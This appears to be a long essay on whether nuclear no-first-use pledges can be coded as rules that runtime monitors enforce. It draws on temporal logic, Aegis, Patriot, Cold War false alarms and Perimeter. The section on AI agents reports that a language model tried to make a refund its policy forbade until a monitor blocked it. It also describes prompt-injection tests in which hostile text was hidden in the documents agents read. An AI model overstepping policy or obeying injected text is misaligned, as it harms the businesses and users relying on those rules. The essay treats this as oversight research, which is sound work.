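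American officials gradually accepted that the underlying principles were binding anyway, but word was slow to reach the people who chose the targets. In 1995 military lawyers at STRATCOM complained that officers there still believed the law did not apply to nuclear operations. The command then trained 96% of its personnel in the law and included legal questions in its 1997 nuclear exercise. Between 2011 and 2013 its commander, General Robert Kehler, oversaw a full review of the targets. He recalled that when his staff exercised the war plans, "the lawyer was sitting next to me". In 2013 the Obama administration announced that all nuclear plans must be consistent with the law.

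Dill and Sagan find that this led planners to pay more attention to civilian deaths and target fewer industrial sites. But officials who believed that deterrence required threatening an enemy's system of political control interpreted the law to keep such targets legal, although most countries read it more strictly. The plans are still classified, and some of the interviewees had helped write them or the policy behind them, so outsiders can't check how large the changes were.

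No first use would be simpler to apply than proportionality, but it would face the same institutional obstacles. The American experience suggests that a public statement affects war plans when someone turns it into orders, trains staff in it and tests it in exercises, which can take decades. It also suggests that planners will look for an interpretation that lets them keep the options they consider essential.

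Arms Control Wonk (2009) proposed that the president issue no first use as an executive order instead of only declaring it. Planners would have to work from the order unless the president overrode it in an emergency. This order would be the best source for an engineer writing constraints for a machine, because it would be both the pledge and the guidance behind the war plan.

### What each gap would do to a machine

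Governments' nuclear pledges diverge from their war plans because of deception, hedging, delegation or drift. A machine built from only the pledges or only the plans would fail differently depending on the cause.

If the Soviet leaders' no-first-use pledge was a deception, a launch system that enforced it would have rejected the General Staff's order to pre-empt at the Rhine. That would have been good for everyone else, but the General Staff would never have accepted a system that could block its orders without a way to bypass it. Software built from the war plan would have recommended a massed strike once the signs of NATO's preparations passed some threshold, based on evidence that the Soviets themselves distrusted. Software built from either NATO's public strategy or its war plan would have offered a nuclear option to a president who might have privately resolved never to take one.

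A government that hedges means to keep its pledge in most cases but reserves the right to break it in the worst ones. Suppose that China had secretly decided to make an exception for conventional attacks on its nuclear missiles. A lock based on the public text would then hold the missiles in their silos while American bombs destroyed them, against the wishes of the leaders who installed it. If programmers coded the exception instead, they would create a written record of something the government had deliberately kept off paper, and a spy who found it could discredit the pledge. India's exception is easier to handle because it is published, but a system that still used the 1999 draft would block a nuclear response to a biological attack, which current doctrine allows.

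The texts on delegation differ on who may order the use of nuclear weapons. A lock built to match Johnson's speech in Seattle would have accepted orders only from the president. If a Soviet strike had killed him and his successors, the lock would have stopped the retaliation that Eisenhower's instructions were meant to guarantee. A lock built to match the instructions would have accepted orders from a general. Before October 1968, it might also have helped to start a nuclear war over a conventional attack if the president could not be found in time.

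War plans can diverge from declared doctrine without anyone acting in bad faith. The Warsaw Pact formally adopted a defensive doctrine in 1987, yet its armies were still simulating nuclear strikes in June 1990. Boll doubts that the new doctrine was simply a trick, since NATO could observe the exercises. The STRATCOM officers who thought the law did not apply to them were also working from an outdated idea of their government's policy. Software could make this problem worse, because a program keeps applying the plan or pledge it was given until someone replaces it. A program that contained the old plan would keep proposing strikes the government had since renounced. One that was given the new pledge before the plan was rewritten might reject every option in the plan, and officers would learn to ignore its warnings.

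Drift is the only one of these gaps that a government would have no reason to keep. A government could require a software review whenever the pledge or the plan changed, but the reviewers would need permission to read both. In most nuclear-armed states, very few people have seen the plan, and those who write the public statements often haven't.

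## Can a pledge be written as a rule a computer can follow?

No first use has a simple logical structure, because it forbids one act until one event has happened. China's army put it in almost that form in its General Combat Regulations of 1975, which stated that China would "absolutely not use nuclear weapons first" and would use them only on the order of the supreme command, after an enemy had used them. But even if a government's pledge and war plan agree, someone has to define every term in the rule before a program runs, because the program can't ask a superior what a term means, as a soldier could.

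### From a sentence to a formula

In plain words, the rule is never to launch a nuclear weapon unless we have already suffered a nuclear attack. Computer scientists write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The ones that matter here are "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "once" (O), which means at some earlier time. If L stands for "we launch a nuclear weapon" and A for "we suffer a nuclear attack", no first use becomes:

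G(L → O A)

No first use can be written as the rule that whenever a state launches a nuclear weapon, it has already suffered a nuclear attack. The rule does not require a launch after an attack, so a state that never launches satisfies it.

A program applies the rule by keeping a record of events and searching it for an attack whenever someone orders a launch. If the record shows an attack on Tuesday, a launch on Wednesday complies with the rule. But a launch on Tuesday with no earlier attack breaks the rule immediately, even if an attack follows on Wednesday.

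Programmers already use rules of this form in commercial software. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language for AI agents with a predicate called "Before". One of its rules makes a customer-service agent confirm a customer's identity before opening their order. No first use similarly requires that a nuclear attack occur before a nuclear launch.

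"Before" can also compare the details of two events, for example to require that the file an agent reads is the same file it opened earlier. A nuclear rule needs this feature because G(L → O A), as it stands, would let a country that B had attacked launch at C. After a Soviet nuclear attack, it would have allowed the strikes on China that American standing instructions called for until 1968. To rule out such launches, the programmer has to write that a launch at country *x* requires an earlier attack by country *x*.

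"Once" has no time limit either. An attack in 2030 would still permit a launch in 2060, even if the two countries had made peace decades earlier. Temporal logic can address this with the operator "since" (S). If C stands for a ceasefire, the rule becomes G(L → (¬C S A)), which allows a launch only if there has been an attack and no ceasefire since. But then someone must tell the machine that a ceasefire has begun, and decide what happens if the ceasefire collapses into conventional fighting.

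The word "first" also has to be defined. The United States used nuclear weapons in August 1945, so a program with that fact in its records and a rule that China must never be the first to use nuclear weapons would treat the rule as impossible for China to break. Human readers understand that the pledge concerns a particular conflict, but the programmer has to write that into the rule and define when a conflict starts.

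### Two pledges and five cases

China's November 2025 white paper is the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The white paper's section on nuclear arms control defines neither "first" nor "use". India's 2003 text is more specific but also leaves gaps.

| What the rule must settle | China, 2025 | India, 2003 |
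|---|---|---|
| Whose territory or forces? | Not stated | Indian territory, or Indian forces anywhere |
| Which weapons? | Nuclear | Nuclear, with an option for major biological or chemical attacks |
| Detonation or detected launch? | "Use", undefined | "Attack", undefined |
| How long ago? | Not stated | Not stated |
| By whom? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What size of reply? | Not stated | "Massive" |

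Each gap is a question that diplomats have been able to leave undecided. If Russia and NATO exchanged nuclear strikes in Europe, it is unclear whether China's pledge would still bind it in a separate war over Taiwan. A government might or might not count a radiological bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, as a nuclear weapon. A smuggled warhead could go off in a port without anyone knowing who had sent it.

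Governments could agree on some of these definitions. China's State Council Information Office reports that China has led the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. A shared glossary would be a sensible place to define "use".

Both countries also restrict their targets. India's doctrine includes "non-use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear weapon states". China makes a similar promise that also covers nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the Foreign Ministry wording quoted in the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) is unconditional. To turn these promises into a rule, an engineer would need a list of protected countries. China has not said publicly whether its promise covers allies that rely on the US nuclear guarantee, so nobody outside its government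 could say whether Japan belongs on the list.

With the missing scope filled in, China's pledge might become a rule that allows a launch at *x* only if another state has already used a nuclear weapon in the current conflict and *x* has nuclear weapons of its own. India's might become a rule that allows a launch at *x* only if the Political Council has authorised it and *x* has made a nuclear attack, or a major biological or chemical attack, on Indian territory or forces.

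A programmer turning India's nuclear doctrine into rules would have to write its exception for chemical attacks into two other rules. India's Prime Minister's Office set out the doctrine in numbered points. One allows nuclear retaliation only against a nuclear attack, and another promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. The exception comes directly after that promise and begins with "However", and a human reader takes it to override both points. If the programmer instead took the natural approach of making each point a separate rule and allowing a launch only if all of them permit it, the nuclear-only rule would block every nuclear reply to a chemical attack, and the exception would never have any effect.

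The table below applies the two texts to five cases. For comparison, the last column applies the crude rule, whose only condition is that sensors detect a nuclear explosion at home.

| Case | China's wording | India's wording | Crude sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy nuclear weapon explodes on home soil | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An enemy uses chemical weapons on troops abroad | Blocked | Undecided: depends on whether the attack is "major" | Blocked |
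| Sensors report incoming missiles, but nothing has exploded | Undecided: depends on whether "use" begins at launch | Undecided: depends on whether an "attack" begins at launch | Blocked |
| Conventional weapons hit missile silos | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| One of the state's own warheads explodes by accident | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The two texts give a definite answer in seven of the ten cells. That is a fairly good result for sentences nobody wrote for a computer, and it fits Hart's view that general rules have a settled core. But the undecided cells are awkward ones. Both texts leave open the case of a missile warning, when a leader would have the least time to interpret the pledge. China says it is improving its early warning and "rapid response". If it plans to launch on warning and still regards itself as faithful to its pledge, it must believe that an enemy "uses" a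 nuclear weapon by firing it, and an engineer would have to write that belief into the rule.

The wording of China's pledge is clearer than its policy may be about a conventional attack on its missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* reports that some Chinese officials privately insist they would treat a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces as a nuclear attack. An engineer who asked those officials what counts as a nuclear attack would write a different program from one who had only the white paper.

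The accident is the only case in which the crude rule permits a launch that both texts forbid. The sensors correctly detect a real explosion, but the crude rule has no condition about who caused it. India's text includes such a condition in the word "attack".

### Why a ban is easier to enforce than a threat

A correct formula still needs a device that can enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, works out what one common kind of device can enforce. The device is a monitor that runs alongside a program, checks each step before the program takes it, and halts the program if the step would break the rule. The check can use a record of the program's past steps but no information about its future ones. Most firewalls and access controls work this way, and so would a no-first-use lock.

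Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which stipulate that some bad thing never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the rule makes anyone safer. The monitor observes only one run of the program, so it must be possible to tell from that run alone whether the rule has been broken. The program might stop before a later step could correct a breach, so once a run has broken the rule, every continuation must also count as a breach. Any breach must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never be able to act on it.

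No first use meets all these conditions. The monitor needs only two states, "not yet attacked" and "attacked". It halts any launch in the first state, and when it registers an attack, it moves to the second and allows launches. Schneider's example is nearly the reverse, a rule that lets a program send messages only until it has read a certain file.

A promise to retaliate has a different form, G(A → F R), which means "always, if we suffer a nuclear attack, then eventually we reply". However long the state waits after an attack, it has not yet broken this rule, because it could still reply later. The monitor can therefore never detect a breach. Even if it could, it could only halt the program, which would not launch anything.

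Schneider illustrates this with a shop. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can choose to do nothing. Similarly, a lock could stop a missile force from doing anything except retaliate, but it couldn't make the force retaliate.

Adding a deadline to a duty to respond does not make it enforceable. "Reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the breach occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor would have to stop the clock to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. In a computer system, a ban on logging in for three units of time after a failure is enforceable, because only a login can break it and the monitor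 can block logins. A duty to deliver within three units of a request is unenforceable, because the passage of time breaks it. A state's monitor can only observe a nuclear attack on the state, but a no-first-use rule is still enforceable because only a launch by the state can break it, and the monitor can block launches.

India's doctrine contains both kinds of commitment. Its statement that "nuclear retaliation to a first strike will be massive" can mean that India will certainly retaliate, which no lock can guarantee. It can also mean that India will not retaliate on a smaller scale, which a lock could enforce. If Pakistan fired one small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks in the desert, the lock would block a limited response and leave the prime minister to choose between a massive strike and none. Shyam Saran, then convener of India's National Security Advisory Board, said in 2013 that India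 would retaliate massively whatever the size of the attack. It is less clear that an Indian government would want a machine to enforce that policy.

The theorem applies only to monitors that work by halting a system. Basin and colleagues mention later designs that can also insert actions, and such a machine could enforce massive retaliation by launching the missiles itself. But this would give a machine the power to fire, and India has promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. India could encode no first use without giving a machine that power.

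Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, even though it forbids things the original allowed. A monitor that blocked every launch forever would therefore enforce no first use, so calling the pledge enforceable doesn't mean that legitimate launches would get through. Using several monitors together can block more of these launches. If the no-first-use lock, the authorisation lock and the target check each wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate launches, independently of one another, together they would block almost 3%.

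Schneider also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and that the rule's author has to find them all. In a nuclear force, the ways to launch would include any manual procedure for use when the computers fail. The monitor must also be protected from whatever it restrains, since a crew that could edit its records could add an attack that never happened.

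### Doctrine statements and Patriot's rules

Armed forces have been turning instructions about force into code for decades, mostly in air defence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces this to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers, which led the US military to automate parts of its air defences soon after the war. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's Patriot missile system can both select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions.

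The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Crews control its automatic behaviour with if-then rules about the objects on the radar, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. An invented example is "If an unidentified object is within 20 miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 600 knots and heading for the ship, then engage it." *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to the "manual insertion" of doctrine into the combat system to select its automated reactions.

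People therefore keep a good deal of control, because they write the statements for the waters they are in, choose which ones to activate, and decide how much the machine may do without them. Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes settings that range from full manual control to one in which the ship fires at anything matching the statement unless somebody intervenes. In the best-known Aegis disaster, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Her captain had authorised the shot, so it was not a failure of this automation.

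An Aegis doctrine statement, despite its name, has the opposite logic to a nuclear pledge. "If the object matches, fire" makes a match sufficient for firing, whereas no first use makes a nuclear attack necessary for firing and leaves the rest of the decision to people. Aegis shows that a navy can write rules of engagement as code and trust them in combat. It is weaker evidence that anyone could write a restraint this way. Its conditions are also far simpler, because the ship's own radar measures speed, height and heading, while "nuclear attack by country *x*" is a conclusion about who did what.

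A rule can fail when its categories are defined too broadly, as happened with the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were based on the many such missiles in service around the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required, so the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft.

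The rule let a battery defend itself against a missile aimed at its radar, which was reasonable, but the coded definition of such a missile was wrong for the place where the battery was operating. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the human check did little to correct the error. The inquiry found that their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

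On April 2 Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Scharre's account, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending to wait, but the crew did not realize that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was designed for heavy missile attacks and ran largely automatically, so it was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The panel recommended giving operators more control. Americans for Responsible Innovation would address this kind of brittleness during design, because it thinks operators can do little about it once the weapon is in service.

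An engineer coding "nuclear attack" would have to decide how broadly to define it, as the Patriot programmers did with their targets. A broad definition would open the lock after events that are not nuclear attacks, while a narrow one would keep it shut after some that are. For Patriot, the broad definition seemed cautious because missing a real missile could kill the crew. Missile officers might also prefer a broad definition, since a lock that stayed shut could stop them from retaliating.

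### An ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came closer to encoding a restraint than the designers of Aegis or Patriot did. In work for the US Army from the mid-2000s, described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. The governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

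Arkin encoded prohibitions from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking cultural property, and obligations from the mission's orders, which identified what the robot was supposed to attack. The governor allowed the robot to fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. It then compared weapons and aiming points to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the target's military value, and withheld permission if it found no acceptable combination.

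In one simulation, based on a decision by American forces in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone detected a large group of fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked it from firing because of their location. People still had to write the constraints, supply the mission orders and estimate the value of the targets. Arkin's design also let a human operator override the governor.

A no-first-use rule would be one more prohibition in this design. Despite their name, Arkin's "obligations" only help to decide whether an attack may go ahead. The governor is therefore the kind of monitor Schneider described, with some ability to adjust what it lets through.

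The simulations tested only the governor's reasoning, because the simulated drone received the identity of the fighters and the boundary of the cemetery as data. On a real battlefield a robot would have to work out who was a fighter, and Arkin acknowledged that this was a hard, unsolved problem. Critics such as the British roboticist Noel Sharkey thought this problem undermined the whole project, because the laws of war depend on that judgement. The objection is weaker for a nuclear lock, which would have to recognise one rare and enormous event instead of judging every person in a crowd. But nobody fielded the governor, so there is no record of how it would have handled bad data or an impatient commander.

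### Runtime rules for AI agents

Since 2025 researchers have built similar monitors for language models that act as agents. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for instance to issue a refund. A monitor can check each request before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be to ask the user for confirmation. A planning program could use such a rule to make a president acknowledge that an option broke his own policy.

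Kamath and colleagues also checked the order of events. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a record of the agent's calls. When the model proposes a new call, a logic solver works out whether adding it to the record would make a breach unavoidable. If so, the system discards the call and has the model try again.

Tests of the monitor Agent-C used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100% and completed slightly more of their tasks. One test customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account when the company's policy allowed only the original credit card or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and tried to make the payment anyway, but Agent-C blocked it.

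A perfect score here means that the system always followed the rules as the researchers coded them. That follows almost directly from the design, which blocks every call until the solver approves it. The score does not show that the code captured everything the company meant.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) builds on Schneider's work and provides some evidence about that gap. Its system, ContrAgent, uses a language model to turn written procedures into temporal-logic rules, then translates each rule back into English for people to review. In tests across seven kinds of customer service, the agent on its own refrained from only 32% of the tasks the procedures forbade. The researchers compared three ways of restraining it.

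| Method | Forbidden tasks blocked | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 32% | 91% |
| Procedures written into the model's instructions | 94% | 64% |
| A second language model judging each call | 98% | 24% |
| ContrAgent's coded rules | 98% | 90% |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the coded rules still blocked 98%. This is a strong argument for putting a prohibition as short as no first use outside the model. The middle rows also matter for deterrence, because a restraint that refused three-quarters of legitimate actions would be useless in a nuclear force.

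Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, and the coded rules caught about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential piece of input data raised this to only 75.4%. No rule covered the remaining breaches. Those procedures had up to 17 constraints for a single task, so a one-line pledge should be easier to cover, though India's pledge is already longer than one line because it includes exceptions and target restrictions.

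Schneider's limit also applies to ContrAgent. If a rule requires the agent to send a confirmation at some point after a refund, the monitor cannot report a breach while the session continues. It lists the duty as pending, reminds the agent at the end, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation. Someone can check for missing confirmations when a customer-service session ends, but there may be nobody left to check whether a promise of retaliation was kept.

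A test that hid hostile text in the documents agents read revealed a more serious gap for nuclear advice. Across 22 models, ContrAgent's rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of those attacks distracted the agent, and others caused harm through its written answer. A monitor that checks actions would not stop a planning agent from arguing for a first strike in the text of a briefing, though it would stop the agent from adding one to the president's list of options if that required a tool call.

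Agent-C and ContrAgent both assume that the record of events is accurate. Kamath and colleagues assume that the information their rules consult is consistent and that no other process changes it. Xiao and colleagues rely on the surrounding software to report events faithfully. In one set of tests, they coded only the 37 rules that could be checked from the agent's own calls, leaving out any that needed facts from the company's database. A no-first-use rule could not be checked this way, because whether it permits a launch depends entirely on something that happened outside the system.

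## Can a machine tell that an attack has begun?

A no-first-use lock could follow its rule perfectly and still let a state start a nuclear war. The lock would open when its record showed a nuclear attack, but that record would consist only of reports from sensors, computers and communication links. If a report falsely indicated an attack and the leader fired, the state would have used nuclear weapons first and the monitor would register no breach.

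### What an alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any given hour is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in an hour without an attack. All figures in this example are invented.

In 10 million hours, the system would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be real, so a lock that opened at every alarm would usually open when there was no attack.

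The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the prior (the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. If two countries are close to war and the prior is 1 in 100, an alarm from the same equipment is 99% likely to be real.

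A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such sensors would both raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But most of that benefit disappears if both send their data through one computer, and a fault there has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of making both appear to report an attack.

| Prior chance of attack per hour | Sensors that must agree | Shared fault per hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
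|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One | None | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | One | None | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two | None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two | 1 in 100,000 | About half |

The shared fault is a tenth as common as either sensor's own errors, but it causes nearly all the false alarms that remain. The prior in this example is pessimistic, since it implies an attack about every 11 years. With a prior of 1 in a million, an alarm from one sensor would be real about 1% of the time, and an alarm from both sensors would be real about 9% of the time, allowing for the shared fault.

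Requiring two sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack. While both sensors work, the detection rate falls only from 99% to 98%. In a war, however, an enemy could keep the lock shut by destroying either sensor.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented American false alarms came from shared faults like this one. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the US and Canada, analysed the sensor data and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

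On November 9, 1979, displays at all three showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software simulating an attack had somehow fed the live display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The press heard a simpler explanation, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat it.

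Officers caught the error by checking a second source of evidence, the sensors. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some people were sceptical from the start because tension with Moscow was low.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent its command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no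 display of what they were sending out.

Early on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display began to show missiles too.

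Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is more critical in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), pointing out that officers relied heavily on one display although the sensors contradicted it. On June 6 the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. It took 17 minutes to stand down.

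The senators are right that starting an engine is a long way from launching a missile, but the episode is worrying for anyone designing a lock. The chip was downstream of both the radars and the satellites, so a lock that took its input from NORAD's message would have received a report of an attack that neither had detected.

Waiting for a nuclear explosion might not have solved this. According to a defense secretary's memo that Podvig cites, one display on June 3 showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted". A corrupted message can falsely indicate an explosion as easily as a launch, so a lock would need its own connection to the detonation sensors.

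NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing data. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. An engineer could build the same comparison into a lock, which would have stopped both the 1979 and 1980 errors. It would not help with a fault that corrupted the sensor data before the comparison.

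Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a similar Soviet incident from January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The program simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

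Equipment faults are only part of the problem, because a sensor can correctly detect a missile without showing what it is for. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a more senior conference. Two were the simulated attack and the first chip failure. Another occurred when a radar misidentified a piece of rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. That alarm left Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

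Real missiles set off the fourth alarm. The Soviet Union had fired four from a submarine in a training exercise, and the predicted path of one looked unusual. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but there was no attack.

### Who chooses the prior

In the invented example, raising the prior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 turned a probable false alarm into a near-certain attack. The prior is a judgement about what a rival government intends. No sensor can measure it, so somebody has to put it into the system, either as an explicit figure or as a rule about how much evidence is enough.

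If the engineers fix a low prior probability of attack, the lock will open only on strong evidence, even in a severe crisis, when an attack is more likely and some sensors may be gone. If they let officials raise the prior as tension grows, the lock will open on weaker evidence in the kind of crisis for which the government made its pledge. It would then fail to restrain a leader who has become convinced that an attack is coming.

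Soviet officers mostly assumed that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig thinks this helped them dismiss false alarms, including the 1983 satellite warning that Petrov judged false. American officers followed procedures designed for an attack that could come at any minute, and Podvig thinks this made them slower to dismiss the alarms of 1980.

In the same period, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to estimate the likelihood of an attack systematically. In May 1981 it started Project RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a Western first strike before any missile was launched. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the project from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry.

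The KGB compiled 292 indicators in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Its officers monitored the White House car park, the amount of blood in blood banks, and whether prominent people were moving their families. The KGB created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate the reports. By 1986 the East Germans said they were covering 226 of the indicators, "albeit in varying degrees".

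Both services wanted computers to process all this, but they apparently never solved their problems with software and algorithms. The surviving documents contain no weights for the indicators, no total that would have meant war, and no guidance for analysts on recognising a false positive.

A program that combines such signs can greatly overestimate the chance of an attack if it treats related signs as independent. Suppose each sign is twice as likely to appear if the enemy is preparing an attack. Treating 20 of them as independent would double the odds 20 times, raising a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 91%. But if all 20 came from one military exercise, they should count as a single sign, and the probability would be about 1 in 50,000.

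The KGB's list of indicators was prone to this error. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Jones finds that the exercise and the larger manoeuvres around it would have matched several indicators at once, including troop flights, protective clothing and new message formats. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was, and no RYaN report from that month has surfaced.

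The people collecting the data made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed officials in Moscow, who asked for more. By 1984 a senior KGB officer was worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators, but the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

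Modern software could weight the indicators and account for those that share a cause. But nobody could test the weights properly, because there is no recorded case of a country preparing a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. The KGB described the warning as necessary for retaliation. Fischer, a former CIA officer, suspects the real purpose was pre-emption, which would mean breaking the Soviet pledge of 1982 because of a checklist.

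### Perimeter, in the documents and in legend

The Soviet command system for long-range nuclear missiles handled false reports better than RYaN did. Podvig has reconstructed how it worked from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. In peacetime the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not give one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after that, the leaders could decide not to respond.

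This procedure resembles a no-first-use rule in two stages. Leaders set the prior by deciding whether a warning was serious enough for the preliminary command, and an explosion supplied the evidence. However, the equipment did not strictly enforce the second stage, and Podvig notes that leaders could technically have ordered a launch on warning alone. The procedure also covered only strategic forces, so it is consistent with the evidence that Soviet armies in Europe rehearsed using nuclear weapons first.

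Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985 according to West Hawaii Today (2012), was designed for an attack that killed the leaders before they could order a launch. Its rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missile silos. The preliminary command gave a reserve command post the authority to launch, but only after the post had confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

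*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Isegoria, 2009) reports that the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system in *Wired* as a chain of four if/then checks. Someone first had to switch it on. It then checked data from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion, and checked whether it still had contact with the war room. If it had lost contact, authority passed to the duty officers in a bunker.

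According to legend, Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", would have launched the missiles by itself. RAND, an American research organisation, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a nuclear launch without oversight from national leaders. Former Soviet officials gave American interviewers conflicting accounts. General Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said it had been deployed for use only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

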